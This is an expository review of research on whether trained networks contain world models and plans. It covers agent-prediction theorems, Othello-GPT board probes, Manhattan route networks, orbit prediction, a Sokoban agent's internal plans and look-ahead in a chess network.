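The first theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always observes the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half the best chance of success and reveals nothing. The guarantee is also looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the new bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

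Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original alternatives allow successes and failures in many orders, but for a non-random agent, a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures is enough. Suppose a perfect robot prefers three failed pushes in a row to a single success, but a single success to four failures in a row. Then (1−P)⁴ ≤ P ≤ (1−P)³, so two questions are enough to place P between about 0.28 and 0.32.

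The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it, so it doesn't need to know where it is. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely before it starts. This works because the agent has unlimited time and because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. That limits what the theorem implies about an agent whose training rewards it for what its sensors show.

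### Predicting an agent in new situations

These theorems let the observer set the agent's goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt instead consider an observer who can only watch an agent pursue one aim in one environment before that environment changes. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its internal model rates as best. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. The model is causal, so it also covers what would happen if someone forced a variable to a certain value.

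Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, and the system can't tell which type it is treating. Types 1 and 4 have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 0 cures types 3 and 4, and treatment 1 cures types 1, 2 and 4. Now the system has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Bellot, Richens and Everitt construct two causal models that agree on all the observations but disagree about these new patients:

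| Situation | Cured by treatment 0 | Cured by treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was healthy anyway. They differ about types 2, 3 and 5, whom the observer has never seen with healthy blood pressure. Even after watching the system choose treatment 1 many times, the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose for patients on the drug.

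Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. For each decision d, let q(d) be the share of past cases in which the variable already had its new value, and let m(d) be the average outcome in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system has no other information about a case, the observer can rule out a decision d* when some other decision d satisfies

q(d)·m(d) > q(d*)·m(d*) + 1 − q(d*).

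The left side is the worst case for d, in which every unfamiliar case turns out badly, and the right side is the best case for d*, in which every unfamiliar case turns out well. In the example, 40 percent of patients already had healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 cured all of them and treatment 0 cured half. The worst case for treatment 1 is 0.4 and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out that the system would choose treatment 0. If 90 percent had already had healthy blood pressure, the figures would be 0.9 and 0.55, and the observer could rule it out.

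Watching the agent in several environments tightens these bounds. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Bellot, Richens and Everitt also report that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

The procedure of Richens and colleagues would not fully close this gap because, as they point out, transition probabilities usually don't show which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. An agent could know exactly how often each treatment leads to both healthy blood pressure and recovery without knowing whether the blood pressure causes the recovery. It can achieve its goals without knowing this, but it can't predict the effect of the new drug. Richens and Everitt had earlier addressed this kind of causal knowledge, showing that an agent that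 adapts to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model.

### Where the model is and what it describes

The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would recover the same transition probabilities from a lookup table that lists the action the agent would take for each history and goal. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that some component stores the model or that the agent consults it. Richens and colleagues say that their proof does not establish that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

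They do conclude that the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is true only of the activations taken together, across many goals. When the robot flashes green, its activations only need to determine which alternative it chooses. The observer gets the figure of 0.3 by comparing the robot's answers for different values of k. To find out whether the network computes and uses that figure, researchers have to probe and change its activations.

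Richens and colleagues argue that such interventions risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to act sensibly after an edit to its supposed world model assumes that it has a causal model in the first place. The risk is smaller if researchers measure whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted and are prepared to find that it does not.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* represents an agent's "beliefs" as a causal model, a mathematical description that tracks the agent's decisions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt don't claim that the agent's internal structure resembles this model. Richens and colleagues note that an observer may be able to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts completely at random, which clearly doesn't need a world model.

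All these results concern the agent's environment, not its strategy. Two robots in the same building could both achieve every goal as well as possible, even if one always goes left and the other always goes right when two routes are equally good. An observer would soon learn to predict both, but the procedure would recover the same world model from each, because it recovers a model of the building. A robot that plans with its world model could work out its own next few moves from the model and its goal. The theorem does not show that any agent does this, and even a robot that did might have no record of its preference for going left.

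## Networks that predict Othello moves and taxi routes

A network that predicts legal moves in a board game may keep track of the board, or it may have memorised which moves tend to follow which. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, established a method for distinguishing the two. They trained a network only on sequences of Othello moves, probed it for an internal representation of the board, and then altered that representation to see whether the predictions changed to match.

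They used Othello, a two-player game with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with 512 activations each. Its input is a list of the squares played so far. Nobody gave it the rules, and before training it had no information about which squares were neighbours.

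Li and colleagues trained one version of their network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The top predicted move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the first version, 5.17 percent for the second, and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

Every Othello game opens with one of four moves. To test for memorisation, the researchers removed all games with one of these openings from the training data, which cut out a quarter of the possible games. The retrained network's error rate was still only 0.02 percent. This rules out a table of whole games, like the one that played tit for tat, but not a large stock of regularities about move lists, since those could carry over to new games.

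### Reading the board

A list of moves shows which squares are empty, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Colours are harder to work out, since a disc may change colour many times. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20.4 percent of the time in every layer. A more powerful probe, a two-layer network, was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time in the seventh layer.

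The two-layer probe might have picked up traces of the moves and computed the board from them itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe could score well on parts of speech by memorising that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the network encodes about grammar. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, introduced in the first section, test for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurs. They found that the gap between accuracy on real and random labels was larger for linear probes than for small networks that were similarly accurate on parts of speech.

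The random-label check can itself be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Activations that identify a word already contain enough information to look up any label attached to it.

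Li and colleagues tested whether the probes were computing the board themselves by training the same probes on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. The copy's random weights also preserve traces of the moves, so a probe able to compute the board from those traces should have done well. The two-layer probe's error on the copy never fell below 25.4 percent, so most of what it read in the trained network came from training.

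### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT encodes the board linearly, in terms of whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. A linear probe was up to 99.6 percent accurate with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75 percent with "black", "white" and "empty".

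This code suits the task because the rules are the same for both players. A single rule about "mine" and "yours" covers both, whereas a network that encoded discs as black or white would need a separate rule for each colour.

A simplified example shows why linear probes couldn't read the colours. Suppose one activation, x, is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another, y, is +1 when Black is the current player and −1 when White is.

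| Current player | Disc | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | +1 | +1 |
| White | black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | white | −1 | +1 |
| White | white | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe computes ax + by + c and outputs "black" if the total is positive. The totals for the two black discs add up to 2c, as do those for the two white discs. To classify all four correctly, the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, but they are equal, so no choice of weights works. A two-layer probe can combine x and y to recover the colour. About half the squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that classified all of these correctly and assigned colours to the rest at random would score about the 75 percent observed.

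### Changing one square

A probe can read the board accurately from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information to choose moves. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed the colour of one disc. They repeated the edit in successive layers because the network otherwise tended to restore the original colour. They then took the network's N highest-rated moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the legal moves missing from that list and the illegal moves in it.

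On 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, while its original predictions averaged 2.68 when scored against the edited board. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible positions are a harder test of the memorisation hypothesis because no training game contained them.

The linear code made the edit simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a vector in the direction of "mine" or "yours" and got 0.10 errors. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc and gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

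Together with the probes, these results are strong evidence that Othello-GPT has a state representation of the board, by Yetman's conditions. Nanda and colleagues also found some evidence about how it represents change. They identified a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracting it shifted the model's predictions towards those for a board where one of those discs had not flipped.

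### A board built from local rules

The network's internal board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board in these later positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of predicting moves, including simpler ones for nearly full boards, which might combine the fact that a square is empty with a few facts about its neighbours.

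The way the network computes the board is a separate question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report that an analysis by jylin04 and colleagues (2024) found "bags of heuristics" inside a network trained on Othello, and not a coherent world model. A heuristic of this kind might say that if someone has just played in a corner and the next two squares along the edge are occupied, the first of them has probably changed colour. (The example is hypothetical.)

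This finding is compatible with the interventions. Many local rules could jointly produce a board that later layers use, and editing that board would work just as well. But a network that relies on such rules, unlike one that had learned the general rule for trapping discs, could fail in positions for which it lacks the right local rule.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features. The researchers matched these features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy without using labelled examples, and they regard this as considerably stronger evidence than earlier work provided. The result strengthens the case that networks trained on Othello encode the board, but it doesn't add evidence that they compute the board by a general rule.

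### Legal turns on an impossible map

Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that chooses columns at random, without storing anything about the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. Two positions may differ only in which long sequences of moves they allow, and a test of the next move alone won't distinguish them.

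The main example is a set of networks trained on routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in the data. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and then the turns, such as "north, north-east, east". One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with random variations in street length, and one from random walks. Almost all the next turns the networks predicted were legal, and 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

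Vafa and colleagues then applied two tests of longer sequences, called compression and distinction. For compression, they took two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checked whether the network accepted the same continuations after both. For distinction, they took two routes that end in different situations, found the continuations that are legal after only one of them, and measured how many of these the network also accepted after only that route. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn it rated lowest.

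| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, varied | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

A perfect map would score 1.00 or 100 percent on every measure. When there were no detours, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96 percent of the time.

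Finally, they tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers above neighbouring streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to Manhattan's real street map.

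That comparison rules out a correct map with randomly scattered errors, but the network could still have a correct map that it uses badly in particular circumstances, because those errors would not be random.

The Othello-GPT trained on random games did better on the same tests. It scored well on both compression and distinction, and it played almost perfectly after forced moves. The version trained on championship games failed all of these tests, although the two had scored similarly on earlier measures.

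### The map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same random-walk network. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. A linear probe also identified the intersection a turn leads to for 89.2 percent of the legal turns they tested from intersections the probes had not been trained on.

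To check whether the network uses this information, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one turn away from the same destination but required different turns. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted its vector and added the vector for the other. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then chose the right turn for the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8 percent of cases when they used random intersections.

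Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection can become the most active, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happens mostly on long routes, while the taxi is still far from its destination. The journeys used to draw the map had a median of 32 moves between origin and destination, while training rides began nine moves from their destination.

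The compression test is misleading about this network. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at the same intersection, and in every pair the activations represented that intersection correctly at the end of both routes. The network failed the test on 94 of these pairs because it lost track of its location later, during the continuation.

If the network fails because it loses track of its position, strengthening the correct position should repair the failures. Doing so reduced them but did not eliminate them. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, success under detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

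In the first of the networks trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy, so its poor behaviour does reflect a poor map. Both this network and the random-walk network had fallen short on compression and when given detours, and only the internal evidence showed that they had different faults.

Changing the behavioural test can also separate the two faults. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used journeys that required no more planning ahead than the training routes, so that errors would more likely come from faults in the map.

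### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues had meanwhile moved to a different behavioural test, which asks what a network learns easily. In their 2025 paper, they trained a network on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary positions. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.)

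Newton's laws determine a planet's motion from masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network organised its knowledge around these quantities, it should need only a little further training to learn simple functions of them. Vafa and colleagues call this test an inductive bias probe, though it examines outputs and not activations. The network did badly, often giving similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

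They also trained it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true physical state recovered Newton's law every time.

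This is evidence that the network does not readily apply Newton's laws to new tasks. Its activations may still contain the relevant quantities in a form that the extra training failed to use. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem with the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and the best linear readout of the coordinates had an R² of 0.86 with the true values. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute distances or forces.

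Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on continuous coordinates, with some noise added, and varied how many past positions the networks received:

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done, while the network given two seems to use Newtonian forces. The ellipse-fitting network predicted better, so better prediction was not a sign that a network used forces. But the evidence for these methods comes only from linear probes. Liu and colleagues did not change the encoded forces to see whether the predicted orbit changed, so the role condition remains untested.

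The dispute is partly about what "world model" means. A network that fits ellipses has a model of planetary motion under some definitions but not others, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) still calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous".

The 2025 test also seemed to provide evidence against a board model in Othello networks. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a small sample. A transformer already trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for two games that had reached the same board. Networks tended to group different boards that allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors. That network also has an accurate map, and the grouping helps it because confusing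 two such intersections does not immediately cause an illegal turn. A network that groups boards by legal moves may therefore still have a model of the board.

### Directions that change the route

Boards, maps and forces are all parts of the environment. Beckmann and colleagues also found other activations in the taxi network that relate more closely to its own behaviour. One set works like a compass, encoding the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they fixed this compass to point north, the taxi headed roughly north over the next 12 moves. When they removed it, the turns remained legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The compass influences coming turns without specifying each one, so it is at most a very coarse plan.

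The other direction controls how much the taxi wanders. Because the network learned from random walks, it usually meanders and often overshoots its destination, which an observer could describe as its strategy. Changing the activations along this direction moves the network between extreme wandering and nearly shortest routes. A search for a self-model should look first for an internal state like this, which varies with the strategy. But a thermostat's dial also controls the thermostat's behaviour without being a model of it, and these experiments don't show that the taxi network uses the direction to predict or report its own wandering.

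## Game-playing networks that represent their own future moves

The compass inside the taxi network sets a general heading but not the individual turns. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a more specific internal state in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, one that encodes which squares the player will cross and where it will push each box.

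A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player has to push every box onto a target but cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning. It played levels, and the training procedure adjusted its weights to increase the rewards it received. Its designers did not give it a component for predicting what happens after a move. At each step it receives the current board and runs its three layers three times before it moves. Bush and colleagues call each run a tick. The activations carry over from one step to the next, so the results of earlier computation remain available.

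### Better play after a pause

This design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, behaves as if it plans. It solves more levels if researchers make the player stand still for the first few steps. The board doesn't change during those steps, so the network gains only extra computation. The design also outperforms MuZero at Sokoban. MuZero learns an explicit model of its environment and searches through the model's predictions before it moves.

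Bush and colleagues point out that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. A network might mark corners as bad for boxes and then, at each tick, spread the mark to squares from which a box can only end up in a corner. It would make whichever move its other rules favoured, unless that move put a box on a marked square. A pause would help this network too, because the marks would have time to spread, but the network would never encode a sequence of moves.

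Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They consider an agent to be planning if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Earlier definitions also required an explicit world model, which would have ruled out this network.

### Labels taken from the agent's own moves

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read two properties of each square on the board:

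- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never" if it won't enter it again;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.

These labels depend on the agent's later actions, so the researchers had to let it finish each level and then work backwards. Suppose the agent will cross a square twice, entering first from the left and later from below. The square's label is "left" until the first crossing, "below" until the second, and "never" after that. If the agent is going to get a box stuck, the labels record that mistake rather than the solution. A probe that predicts the labels therefore predicts how this agent will play, which may differ from how a good player would.

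Showing that the activations carry this information would not prove much. Sokoban involves no chance, so if the agent always makes its top-rated move, the starting board determines everything it will do. A complete record of the board then meets Yetman's information condition for the agent's whole future. It is more useful to test whether the activations contain this information in a form that the rest of the network could easily use. The probes therefore had to be too simple to solve levels themselves. Each probe takes the 32 activations that a layer produces at one square and scores the five possible answers, which requires 32 × 5 = 160 parameters.

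As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation of the board. They measured success with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct and R is the share of true "left" squares that it finds. They calculated this for each of the five answers and took the average. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because the right answer for most squares is "never". For the middle layer, the averages were as follows:

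| Property | Squares the probe receives | F1 from activations | F1 from raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next entry | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next entry | 3 × 3 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next box push | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next box push | 3 × 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because the raw observation of a square shows only what is on it, while the activations at that square draw on the rest of the board. The larger patch makes the comparison fairer, and the activation probes still do much better. Using the larger patch improves the activation probes very little, which suggests that the network stores information about what will happen at a square in the activations for that square.

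### Plans that improve while the agent waits

If the network uses a pause to plan, the decoded plan should improve during it. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves became more accurate over those ticks in all three layers.

They also built levels in which the obvious first move is a mistake. The agent starts beside a box, which is next to a target in the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target seals the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. The agent had to wait longer when the corridor was longer before it could solve at least half the levels. It needed no waiting steps for corridors of length 2 and three for corridors of length 14.

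The network that spreads marks would probably also need more time for a longer corridor. But it would not produce the sequence that the probes showed in examples from the longest corridors. The decoded plan was at first to push the box into the corridor's mouth. Meanwhile, a path grew backwards from the far end, square by square, and when it reached the mouth, the plan changed to pushing the box out of the way.

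In other examples, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, as in bidirectional search. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed only sometimes. Bush and colleagues take the revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans. This interpretation is the least certain part of their case because it rests on looking at selected levels.

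### Forcing the longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on the decoded plan by changing that plan. They designed levels with a short solution and a long one, and the agent normally takes the short one. In one set of levels, there are two paths the agent can walk to the boxes, and in the other, there are two routes along which it can push one of the boxes to a target. They drew 25 levels for each set and made eight versions of each level by rotation and reflection, for a total of 200 levels per set.

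The researchers used the probe's weights for each answer as a steering vector. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction leading along it until the agent had taken that first step or push. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

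| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. Their success rate also varied widely. For the agent's route, its standard deviation across the five sets of random vectors was between 33 and 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked on many levels and others on hardly any. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer, where the probe vectors did less than twice as well as random ones, and strongest for box routes in the third layer.

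One might object that marking squares "never" works like drawing a wall across them. The edit would then change the network's representation of the board, and the new route would follow from that. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors, the success rate fell much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes' routes. This result gives the objection some support for the agent's routes.

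A further experiment avoids the problem. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels with a corridor that the agent can easily seal by mistake. Without a pause, the agent solved none of them. The researchers then added a single direction at the mouth of the corridor, representing the agent stepping in, and marked nothing as "never". This edit was highly successful in the second layer. To solve the level, the agent had to start by pushing the box aside, which the edit did not specify. An encoded later action had changed an earlier one, as a plan should, whereas the stored bit in tit for tat cannot do this.

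### Harder levels

These levels were small and purpose-built. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own network of the same design and tested similar probes on difficult levels from a standard collection. The probe for box directions predicted at least 90 percent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

The interventions were less successful here. When the researchers changed the encoded direction of a box, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3 percent of cases on average. Many of the failures were edits that would have pushed a box into a place from which it couldn't reach a target. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping a box in this way. When they changed the encoded direction of the agent itself, the figures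 were only 7.1 and 20.7 percent.

That seems to conflict with the results of Bush and colleagues, who found the agent's route easier to change than the box's. A possible explanation comes from a follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the activations for the agent's own path affect its moves only when it isn't pushing a box. In the levels where Bush and colleagues changed the agent's path, the agent was walking to the boxes, so those activations affected its moves.

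### How the network builds a plan

The 2025 paper went beyond probes and examined the weights that compute the plan. Each layer produces 32 activations for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues call each of these 32 positions a channel, so a channel has one activation per square. Many channels have a simple meaning. For example, a high activation in a "box right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box right when one is on that square. Anyone can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

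The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as holding the planned paths. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

The weights between the channels build the plan in several steps:

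1. The image of the board activates path channels on squares next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. If "box right" is active at a square, they activate it at the square to the right, which is where the push would put the box.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase its last few squares, so that a different path can take over.
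4. Where two paths for a box compete, each suppresses the other, and the one with the slightly higher activation wins. When the researchers removed the weights responsible, both paths stayed active.

The weights in step 2 encode how a push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a world model, although nobody trained the network to have one. Guided by their account, the researchers also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. The network then solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls. In simple checks, four other trained networks had the same kinds of channels and weights.

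Taufeeque and colleagues also criticise the earlier probes, including their own. A probe gives weight to any channel that improves its predictions, including channels that merely correlate with the plan. Changing the box channels directly produced the desired action in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for the probe's vectors. For the agent's path, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent respectively.

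It is less clear whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't do this. They had found no internal state that recorded each plan's value. The competition between paths that they described a year later looks more like a choice, but a path's activation is at best a rough measure of its quality.

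### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban may be unusually easy to study because the network's activations correspond to squares on the board. The chess program Leela Chess Zero proposes moves with a much larger network, which has 109 million parameters and also has a separate set of activations for each square. The full program searches through possible continuations before it moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without this search to see whether it looks ahead by itself.

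In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should store information about the coming rook move, perhaps in its activations for h4. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece. They picked a change that greatly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original one, one square at a time.

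Across 22,500 puzzles, copying the activations at the destination of the player's second move had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it would lower a 50 percent probability of the correct first move to 13 percent. Copying the activations at the most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square that differed between the positions, would lower it only to about 37 percent.

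Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the second move's destination back to the first move's. This connection is a single number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting a probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. A simple probe identified the second move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for an untrained copy of the network.

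The labels for this probe came from the puzzles' solutions, not the network's later play. These should mostly match, because the researchers kept only puzzles that the network solves. They also discarded puzzles that the weaker network could solve, so the results concern hard positions where looking ahead is most useful. Unlike the Sokoban network, which carries its plan from step to step, this network starts afresh from the board every time it moves. The encoded rook move influences the knight move that prepares it, but the network has to find the rook move again after Black replies.

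Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though this depends heavily on the position.

A network can represent a plan and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would make if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last one. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working normally.

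Most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent of cases the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe play. When they steered the activations against this preference, the network found the right move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong. Knowing that the network plays cautiously might therefore have been more useful for predicting its actual move than reading only the plan in its middle layers, which included a sacrifice.

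### A plan for one level and a strategy for all of them

The Sokoban agent has a plan representation in the sense defined at the start. Its activations encode specific actions many steps ahead, and changing those activations changes what the agent does, including steps that the researchers did not edit. The network forms these plans by a fairly regular method, and its play has habits that an observer could describe as strategies. This does not show that the network represents those habits, and the 2025 analysis shows how two of them can arise without being represented.

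The agent, which lost a small amount of reward for every step in training, prefers short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's activations don't vary with a route's length. The network extends routes by a few squares per tick, so a short one usually connects a target to a box first and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Like the early queen moves of Dennett's chess program, the preference is a by-product of how the system works and is not explicitly encoded anywhere in it.

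The agent also turns only when it can't continue straight. The cause of this habit is easier to locate, because the weights that extend a path in a straight line are larger than those that bend it. Changing these weights should change the habit, but the network only applies them, just as the one-bit program only runs its line of code.

A third habit looks more deliberate. The agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting point without touching a box, even though this lowers its reward. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that circling gives the network time to improve its plan. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, at least the next 30 steps matched the agent's original path in at least 60 percent of levels. An unfinished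 plan could trigger the circling directly, so the agent could act as if it followed the rule "wait until the plan is ready" without any internal state that represents its tendency to circle.

More probes on the same agent would not show whether it has an internal model of its general strategy, because that strategy, like tit for tat, stays fixed once training ends. Only its plans change from level to level. A better subject would be an agent that sometimes has to minimize steps and sometimes pushes.

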